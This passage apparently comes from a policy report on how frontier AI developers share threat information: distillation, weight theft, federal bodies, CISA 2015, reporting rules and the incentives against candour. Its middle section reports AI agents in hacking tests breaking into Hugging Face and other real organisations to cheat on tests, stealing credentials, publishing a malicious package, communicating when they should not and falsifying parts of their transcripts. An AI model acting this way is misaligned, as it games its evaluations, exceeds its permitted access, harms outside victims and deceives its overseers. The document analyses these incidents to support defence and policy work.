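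Companies can therefore detect more by sharing information. Suppose a copier sends 5,000 requests a day to each of three developers. Each developer sees what might be one busy customer. If the three find that the same payment card is used for all the accounts, they can see that one customer is sending 15,000 near-identical requests a day and collecting answers from all three developers' models, which is much more suspicious.

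A match of that sort is quite likely, because copiers reuse details such as addresses and payment methods. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese developers used proxy services that resell access to several companies' models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time, replacing them as Anthropic banned them, and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. A service on that scale would struggle to use a new address and payment method for every account at every developer.

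The other conditions for a match are also unusually favourable. The copier has to send every request to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. The copying goes on long enough for a warning to be useful. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer also risks little embarrassment by reporting that a foreign competitor has broken its terms of service.

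Someone stealing weights would need far fewer actions than someone distilling a model, might never use the public service, and could set up separate servers to attack each developer. Success against distillation would therefore be weak evidence that these companies could find a weight thief.

It is also unclear how successful the sharing has been. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, which supported its conclusions about who was responsible for the campaigns. It does not say that a partner's evidence led it to discover a campaign. Anthropic also says that it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, but nobody has published a case in which one of those indicators exposed a campaign that the recipient had missed.

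### Developers outside the Forum

The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its director described them to Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). The most obvious American absentee is Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases models, is not a member either. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that both companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are also outside the Forum, and American companies are unlikely to invite developers they accuse of copying them.

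The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models, have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, and will fund the Forum for at least three years. These rules are reasonable for a body that writes safety guidance but less suited to finding spies, because a developer with poor safety reviews can still attract the same attackers and may be the first to notice them. The Forum seems to recognise this. In February it said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It has not named any non-members that have joined.

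Two further industry schemes appeared in the second half of 2026. In August an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and affected organisations would get prompt notice. The Forum's published descriptions contain no such promise. But SAFE was a draft open to public comment, and Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to learn from cases where AI agents go wrong, which need not involve an outside attacker.

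Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things. If those standards covered break-ins and required members to tell one another about them, they would fill the largest gap in the Forum's agreement. The reported outline does not address either point, and nobody has said how the authority would enforce its rules.

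### The federal side

The US government has started or proposed several bodies of its own, mostly for other purposes.

| Body | Purpose | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Exchange information on AI-related threats between government and industry | A draft memo in February 2026, with no launch date |
| Successor to CIPAC | Let officials and infrastructure companies confer | In development at CISA in February 2026 |
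| Gold Eagle | Collect and prioritise software vulnerabilities | At work since July 2026 |
| White House AI task force | Protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks | Active in November 2026, apparently without CISA |

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Six months later Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said officials were still weighing several options and did not want to duplicate what companies already had. He told reporters he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Cybersecurity Dive adds that he wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel it had to set up "a separate, parallel group". The center does not appear to have opened since, and the industry has begun to design its own groups, SAFE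 and the planned standards authority.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies and officials a legal framework for discussing threats, exempt from the public-meeting rules that apply to many federal advisory groups. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in 2025. An AI-ISAC could operate without a successor to CIPAC, but a developer's lawyers would want to know what legal protections cover a frank conversation with officials about a break-in.

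Gold Eagle is further along. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving vulnerability reports. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon are involved. Gold Eagle's main purpose is to handle the large number of software flaws that AI models can now find. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), AI developers and providers of essential services share the flaws they discover to avoid duplicating each other's work. The White House's cyber director did not say which developers take part.

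A company that learns from a vulnerability report that attackers are already using the flaw has a reason to check its old records as well as install the update, and can discover an intruder that way. The White House also promises "threat" information from Gold Eagle but does not say whether that includes traces of particular intruders.

Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the task force have left out CISA, and that experts think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without the agency. CISA's absence could also considerably weaken efforts to find intruders, because its staff found Salt Typhoon on government networks and it regularly helps write joint advisories.

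### A new center or the existing ones

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, thinks the government should not build an AI-ISAC. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is useful because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which are most urgent. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI-related threats, and the center has established ways of exchanging sensitive information with the government. It says that nothing prevents officials from sharing anything they know about AI threats now.

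IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center would compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is also about attacks that use AI, whereas a developer worried about theft of its weights wants to hear about attacks on AI companies, which could justify a separate forum. But an existing center may be better placed to detect those attacks, because the thief will probably use ordinary methods and may try them on a software supplier or cloud company before reaching the developer. A center limited to AI companies might never hear from those victims.

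Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. Many developers already have voluntary channels to the government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, particularly about distillation.

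Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, considers the existing channels inadequate and argues for an AI threat fusion center, where government and industry would combine what they know. Hersman's main example is the June 2026 dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then let it restore them 18 days later. Without shared facts or a routine procedure, the two sides improvised, and trust suffered. Hersman adds that government information about hostile actors' plans for AI remains highly classified, so developers cannot prepare for them.

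Hersman worries mainly about people misusing models, especially in biology, and concedes that channels for sharing unclassified information about cyberattacks are more developed. The point about classified information also applies to theft, perhaps more strongly, because American intelligence agencies might be the only ones to learn that a foreign state was running stolen weights, and someone at the developer would need clearance to hear the warning. The low trust Hersman describes is a problem for this proposal too, because a company that the government has just forced to take two models off the market may hesitate to show that government its security failures.

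The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a single federal collection point for information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national-security intelligence with frontier developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, instead proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, with CISA as its lead agency. Its definition of the sector explicitly includes model weights. Companies with this status can get free help with incidents and threat intelligence tailored to them, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that frontier models will probably get this protection one day, under a new sector or an existing one, but predicted that agencies would fight over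 which of them takes charge.

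## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what each company learned from the others

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared evidence and found that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they broke in to try to cheat on the test, without any human telling them to.

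### Who knew what, and when

The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | | On-call staff trace suspicious network activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
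| 5 July | | Security staff discover a compromised server in the research network and take it offline |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into its production systems | Nobody notices |
| 16 July | Announces the breach, which it found earlier that week | |
| 17 July | Receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network |
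| 20 July | Recognises some of the credentials and reports two further matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them |
| 21 July | | Announces that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face found the intruding agents without outside help. It uses an AI model to pick out the important warnings in its security telemetry, and several of those warnings together revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

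By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later explanation that, while fighting off the intrusion, it had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they were using as a base. Google's engineers reportedly looked inside an attacker's machine in a similar way during Operation Aurora. Hugging Face learned in detail what the agents had done, but it still did not know which model was behind them.

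Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its public statement described the attack in general terms and contained no indicators, such as domains, addresses or account names, that other companies could search for.

### How the two investigations met

When OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they went through files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and found the Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in.

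Two attackers can steal the same password, and OpenAI took this match to mean only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same Organization 1 account, and three matches of different kinds were unlikely to be a coincidence.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of what happened on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answer to confirm the link. Willison, a software developer who assembled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at a security conference in August, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

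Each company already knew about the activity in its own network, so the match did not reveal an intruder to either of them. Hugging Face learned who was behind its break-in, and OpenAI learned that the agents that had misbehaved in its network had also attacked another company.

OpenAI could perhaps have made the connection sooner. On 16 July Hugging Face said that the attack came from autonomous agents, apparently built on a tool for security research. OpenAI was running thousands of agents on hacking tests that week, so it had reason to check whether the attacking agents were its own. Its account mentions no such check, only a question about its data. Some of its staff had seen warning signs since May, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the agents' messages to one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The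 evidence had not passed from one team to another within the company. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Much of this sequence is based on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for the evaluation organisation METR and counted about 700 agents that took part. Their scope did not include how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, and they did not check the claims in its report. Hugging Face's post-mortem is not wholly independent either, because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026).

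### The channel they used

The two companies dealt with each other directly. OpenAI called first as a worried customer and again because it had found someone else's passwords, and neither call required an information-sharing agreement. It helped that OpenAI needed Hugging Face to do something. If OpenAI's staff had simply deleted the agents' files, the companies might have kept investigating separately for longer.

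No public account mentions the Frontier Model Forum taking part. Hugging Face is not one of the Forum's six members, so the members' agreement would not have covered it. The Forum's list of publications, which includes an item from 31 July, has nothing on the incident. The companies' statements also do not mention an ISAC or the police putting them in touch with each other.

On 27 July, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed. On the same day, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies, including Hugging Face and Microsoft, launched an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defence (RTHK, *Tech giants launch AI security alliance after attack*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). The absent companies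 include the one with most of the evidence about attacks like this one, which would limit the alliance if it tried to exchange such evidence.

Reporting rules did not get the evidence to other developers either. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose AI Act covered the incident, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act may not cover future ones. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

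OpenAI found further victims through its own records. By 28 July it had found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly, but did not say whether any of them had already noticed.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted at least one competitor to look for something similar. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on the 30th. The two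 organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so a victim may have gone three months without knowing. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

This is the clearest known case of one AI company's disclosure leading another to discover break-ins. OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic an idea of what might have happened and which records would show it. Anthropic did not match any of OpenAI's indicators, which would have been useless because Anthropic's models had attacked other organisations by other means. Similarly, PwC's first match in Cloud Hopper was based on a technique rather than an indicator.

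Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found the evidence in two days because the records had been in its files since April. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. It did not need a full technical account from OpenAI to find the evidence. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that others in the industry were still asking for one on 24 July, and OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

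Anthropic's list of victims may be incomplete. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry PyPI removed it. One system belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Anthropic gave indicators to PyPI but does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems.

It also urged other AI developers to carry out similar reviews. It is hard to know how many did.

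The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a comparable incident that same week but discovered it differently. According to its *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Agents had been targeting real people and organisations since the 25th. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour, then began auditing older ones for anything it had missed. OpenAI's news a week earlier may have made the staff more alert, but AISI does not say so. An open-source maintainer the agents approached had already refused their malicious code. The maintainer could see that something was wrong but, because the agents used invented identities, presumably did not know that they came from a British government body.

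### Cases that took months to reach the victims

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed another six older cases and announced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The cases came from the training and testing of unreleased models. Some involved misused credentials or files that a model had moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). A wider review showed that agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise.

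The Australian government waited much longer to be told of a breach than Anthropic's victims did once Anthropic had found them. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

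OpenAI may have spent some of that time finding the breach and some reporting it. Both delays hinder the victim's own investigation in the same way. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and was warned on 30 September would have no logs left from June, and would have to rely on what the company responsible chose to tell it.

Outsiders found other cases without access to OpenAI's records. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab, found signs of failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, and the government said there was no sign of a compromise. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently attribute these attempts to them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

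### How far this applies to stolen weights

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study the attackers' own records, which OpenAI held. Victims of espionage almost never get such evidence, since a foreign intelligence service that stole model weights, for example, would not share its records. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that showed what individual agents did and how they reasoned, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The datasets missed a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

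OpenAI also had reasons to cooperate once it knew of the link, even though lawsuits followed. It needed Hugging Face to secure the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server and might have worked out the rest. A foreign state has no such reasons and will not call the developer to ask whether some passwords still work. Without that call, Hugging Face had a log of 17,000 actions but did not know who was responsible, and Transluce could tell Canada only that it had found a resemblance.

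A developer can discover a theft without knowing who did it, so not knowing the culprit is a smaller problem than having no first clue. Hugging Face got its first clue within days, when its own monitoring detected agents that took thousands of actions over a weekend. A patient spy would leave far less for a developer's monitoring to detect.

Anthropic's search is the more useful precedent, because it depended on a competitor's disclosure and needed neither the attacker's help nor a list of indicators. But Anthropic was reading complete transcripts it had recorded of its own models, and a spy who entered through a network appliance would not appear in them. Competitors also knew from OpenAI's announcement to look in their own hacking tests. A developer that announced only the theft of its weights would give competitors a reason to search but no such starting point. To provide one, it would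 have to say which of its systems the spy had used and what traces remained there.

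## What keeps AI developers from being candid with one another

A developer has strong reasons not to tell its competitors how a spy reached its model weights. The Frontier Model Forum names three: regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Congress removed some of the liability in 2015, but it cannot stop competitors from taking advantage of a breach they learn about.

### What the 2015 act protects

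The main American law on exchanging threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or CISA 2015 (distinct from the agency CISA). It lets a company share indicators with other companies or the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, even if other laws would forbid it.

If a developer sends its peers a list of suspicious addresses and an innocent firm whose address is on it sues, the court must promptly dismiss the suit under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). The same applies to suits over the monitoring that produced the list.

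Competitors also worry about antitrust law, because regular private meetings between them can look like a cartel. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* exempts companies that exchange indicators or help one another investigate an attack. But according to the Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act does not permit boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanging customer lists and competitive plans. If hackers break into a supplier that several developers use, the developers may warn one another, but agreeing to stop buying from that supplier could be an illegal boycott.

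Any information a company shares with the federal government under the act is exempt from public-records requests. The U.S. Code also bars officials from using that information to regulate the company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

In return, a company must remove personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat, store what it receives securely, and follow any restrictions the sender sets. The liability protection covers electronic reports to the government only if they go through the Department of Homeland Security's system, with a few exceptions. Many developers have closer ties to the Commerce Department's AI center, and an email to their usual contact there might not qualify.

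Sharing under the act is voluntary, and the act does not require a company that receives an indicator to take action on it or warn anyone. That should reassure lawyers who worry that receiving a warning creates an obligation. But it also means a developer could ignore a competitor's evidence without breaking this law.

### Whether an admission that weights were taken counts

The act protects only "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, but it defines indicators broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) covers methods of getting past security controls, an attacker's command-and-control activity, and the harm an incident caused, including "a description of the information exfiltrated". A developer would therefore appear to be protected if it told its peers "someone copied the weights of our newest model through a backdoor in a network appliance".

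The protection becomes less certain as the developer adds detail, because the information must be necessary to describe the threat or the harm. The developer could argue that the stolen model's hacking skills are part of the potential harm. It would struggle to argue this about the model's release date, which also comes close to the competitive planning that antitrust law forbids rivals to discuss.

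The definitions fit distillation less well. The act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model arguably goes beyond that, but a cautious lawyer would want the law to be clearer. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but should be updated to mention distillation attacks.

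### Two lapses and a deadline of 11 December

Congress set the act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reauthorized through January 2026*, a funding bill restored it on 12 November. It lapsed again after 30 January 2026, and on 3 February another funding bill revived it until the end of September. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that a stopgap law then moved the expiry date to 11 December.

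As of 5 December 2026, the act is in force but has six days left. Its extensions have depended on funding bills, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed the next one as of 30 November.

Few people in Washington oppose the act itself. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reports that the Trump administration and 35 business groups want a long renewal, and that the House put a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, though the Senate's version has none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will agree to a long extension only if Congress also restricts the government's dealings with social media companies over speech.

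The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the act companies might share less, and that the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". The act's two lapses had no such dramatic effect. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. His impression is informal, but it suggests that the uncertainty is a bigger obstacle for AI developers than for banks, which have been sharing since 1999. The Frontier Model Forum is still trying to bring in its first non-members, whose lawyers would be approving an unfamiliar arrangement under a law that might expire within days.

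A lapse can also cause delay. During the first one, a former official said in MeriTalk's *Shutdown leaves cyber info sharing in legal limbo experts warn* that anyone with a new indicator would have to consult the company's lawyers before giving it to the government. If that consultation had lasted as long as the lapse, a recipient that kept logs for 90 days would have lost almost half of those it held at the start. Congress later made the protection retroactive, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but a lawyer deciding in October 2025 could not have counted on that.

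Wiley Connect, a law firm's blog, also credits the act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon. In the passage it quotes, an FBI official praised the carriers for inviting in the bureau's technical teams but did not mention the act.

### When a developer has to report a theft

A developer may also have to report a theft to a government. The rules differ most on whether a theft of weights must be reported even if nobody has been hurt.

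| Rule | Is theft alone enough? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, it must result in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or a public safety agency in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
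| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a first report | The EU's AI Office |
| US incident-reporting law of 2022 | Depends on a rule that is not final | 72 hours | CISA |

Under SB 53, a developer that discovered a foreign state had secretly copied its weights would not have to tell California. The law counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only once the theft has resulted in death or injury. By then, other developers might have long since deleted their logs. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that covered any theft that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

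The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the only one of the four that clearly covers theft itself. It calls for a first report within five days of the developer learning of the breach. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires even non-signatories to report serious incidents, but it defines these by their consequences, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. A non-signatory could argue that a theft with no visible effects does not qualify.

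The U.S. Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 applies to companies in critical infrastructure sectors that meet a definition CISA still has to settle by rule, according to the U.S. Code. AI is not a sector of its own, though some developers might fall under information technology. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule, which has been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

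### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes companies to reporting requirements, they will "rationally limit what they share". Its members would have to comply with such requirements, so they have an interest in keeping them light. But it has a point, because acting on shared information can start a reporting deadline. Suppose developer A sends developer B a domain on Monday, and on Tuesday B finds it in a log of connections from the servers holding its weights. B may now be aware of a breach, so under the EU code it may have until Sunday to file a report that it would not have had to file if it had never searched.

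The reporting duty therefore gives the recipient more reason not to search than it gives the victim not to share. Developer A, the victim, already knows about the theft and must report it under the EU code whether or not it tells B. CISA 2015 does not change this, because it leaves other reporting requirements in place.

The argument for requiring developers to report breaches is that companies withhold the worst news when reporting is voluntary. Service providers breached in the Cloud Hopper campaign told their clients little, and lawyers at two American carriers allegedly told staff not to look for Salt Typhoon. If reporting were compulsory, admitting a breach would also hurt a developer's reputation less, because the developer would only be obeying the law. The Congressional Research Service reads the 2022 law as a decision by Congress that the government needed compulsory reports to get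 a more complete picture of attacks.

But none of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell its peers directly, so they would still depend on the authority to inform them. A better rule would also protect companies that search. It could, for example, count the reporting deadline from when a company confirms a match, and bar regulators from using the search itself as evidence of negligence. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, reports that President Trump's AI task force discussed something similar on 12 November, when it considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force has not adopted any such protection.

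### Lawsuits

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's concession that it could have responded sooner to early signals would be very useful to a plaintiff who has to prove that the attack was foreseeable.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. An admission that a foreign state had stolen a powerful model would strengthen such a case against every developer named in it.

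A lawyer who has read these complaints will probably let the security team say what the attacker did but remove anything about what the company should have noticed. But competitors most need to know what the company missed. If a company disclosed that a spy had used an appliance whose logs it never collected, competitors would learn where to look, but the disclosure would also help a plaintiff show negligence.

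CISA 2015 does little about this. It bars suits over sharing an indicator, but a customer or a state can still sue over the breach and could ask the court to order the developer to hand over its messages to other members. Under the act, giving indicators to the federal government does not waive legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential, but there is no matching provision for giving them to another company. This gap matters because companies often have their lawyers hire the outside investigators so that the findings will be privileged. A developer can reduce the risk by sending only facts such as a domain or a port number and keeping the investigators' report to itself.

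The 2022 law offers stronger protection, since it keeps incident reports out of evidence and prevents plaintiffs from demanding them. If Congress extended that rule to messages between companies, developers could be more candid with one another, and victims could still prove their case from the underlying logs. But a company might send embarrassing documents through a sharing scheme to hide them from plaintiffs, so Congress would have to write the rule narrowly.

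### Government contracts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute in which the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, which still stood in mid-November.

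The dispute was not about a breach, and the government is not known to have designated a developer for admitting one. But if a developer's control over its own model can count as a security risk, a foreign spy's access to that model surely could too. A developer that depends on federal contracts, or whose customers do, has to consider that before telling officials about an intruder.

CISA 2015 limits how the government may use shared indicators. The permitted uses don't include choosing suppliers, but they do include protecting information systems, and the Pentagon could argue that dropping an insecure supplier protects them. The act also doesn't ease concerns about competitors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all sought military business, so a member that confided in the Forum would be telling its rivals for those contracts.

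Developers also take a risk by staying silent. Defence contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and a developer with a defence contract could lose it for hiding one. This threat works well if the theft is likely to come out, for example because the thief demands a ransom, but it is much weaker if only the developer and a foreign intelligence service know about the theft.

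### What companies gain by keeping quiet

Even with perfect legal protection, a developer might prefer to receive evidence and give none. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that decide how much to spend on security and whether to share what they learn. If everyone shares, each company can reach its usual level of security at lower cost. But each does even better if it withholds its own information while the others share. Without some incentive to share, companies in the model therefore break sharing agreements, and the industry invests too little in security.

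A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Developers A and B have each found an intruder. Each would gain 6 from receiving the other's evidence and lose 2, in legal fees and embarrassment, from sharing its own. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| A keeps quiet | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 6 by keeping quiet and only 4 by sharing. If B keeps quiet, A gets 0 by keeping quiet and loses 2 by sharing. A therefore keeps quiet whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 4 if both had shared.

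A reporting duty could change the result if the authority passed the evidence on. A company would then share if the expected penalty for silence exceeded 2, the cost of sharing. The expected penalty is the fine times the chance of getting caught, so if only one hidden theft in ten comes to light, the fine has to exceed 20. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

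*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models companies that compete for the same customers, who value security. In the model, sharing information and investing in security are complements, so more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. Sharing is also more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, and larger companies benefit more from it.

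To include a simplified form of this complementarity in the game, suppose that each company gains an extra 3 when both share, because the combined evidence reveals more and customers trust the whole industry more. The top left cell becomes 7, 7 and the others stay the same. A now does better by sharing if B shares (7 against 6), but still does better by keeping quiet if B keeps quiet. Mutual sharing and mutual silence are both stable, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Mutual sharing is stable only if the extra gain from it is greater than what a company loses by sharing, here 3 against 2.

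Some of Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions fit AI developers well. The companies are large, and many customers could switch from one model to another. But a theft of weights barely affects customers, so a developer that prevents one will not attract many of them, and much of the extra gain disappears. Sharing also costs much more than it does for an ordinary breach, given the lawsuits and contracts at stake. The first version of the game therefore probably describes weight theft better.

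Jailbreaks and distillation fit the second version better, since developers can admit to them with little harm to themselves. They are also what the Forum's members are best known for sharing information about.

Neither version of the game accounts for repeated dealings, which usually encourage cooperation. Six companies that deal with one another every week can reward openness and punish any member that only takes. But they can punish a member for withholding information only if they know it did so. If a developer shares jailbreaks generously but says nothing about an intruder near its weights, the other five will probably consider it an exemplary member.

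## The anonymity problem when only a few developers share

A developer that fears lawsuits or lost contracts might still share its evidence if nobody could tell whose it was. Large sharing bodies have long offered such anonymity. The financial sector's sharing center took in reports through a database that concealed the sender's name. Staff can also delete details that point to the victim, such as the names of its machines. Or the victim can identify itself only to a trusted go-between, which passes on the evidence without naming the source.

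All these methods hide the victim among a group of organisations, any of which might be the source. This group is called the anonymity set.

### Five candidates or five thousand

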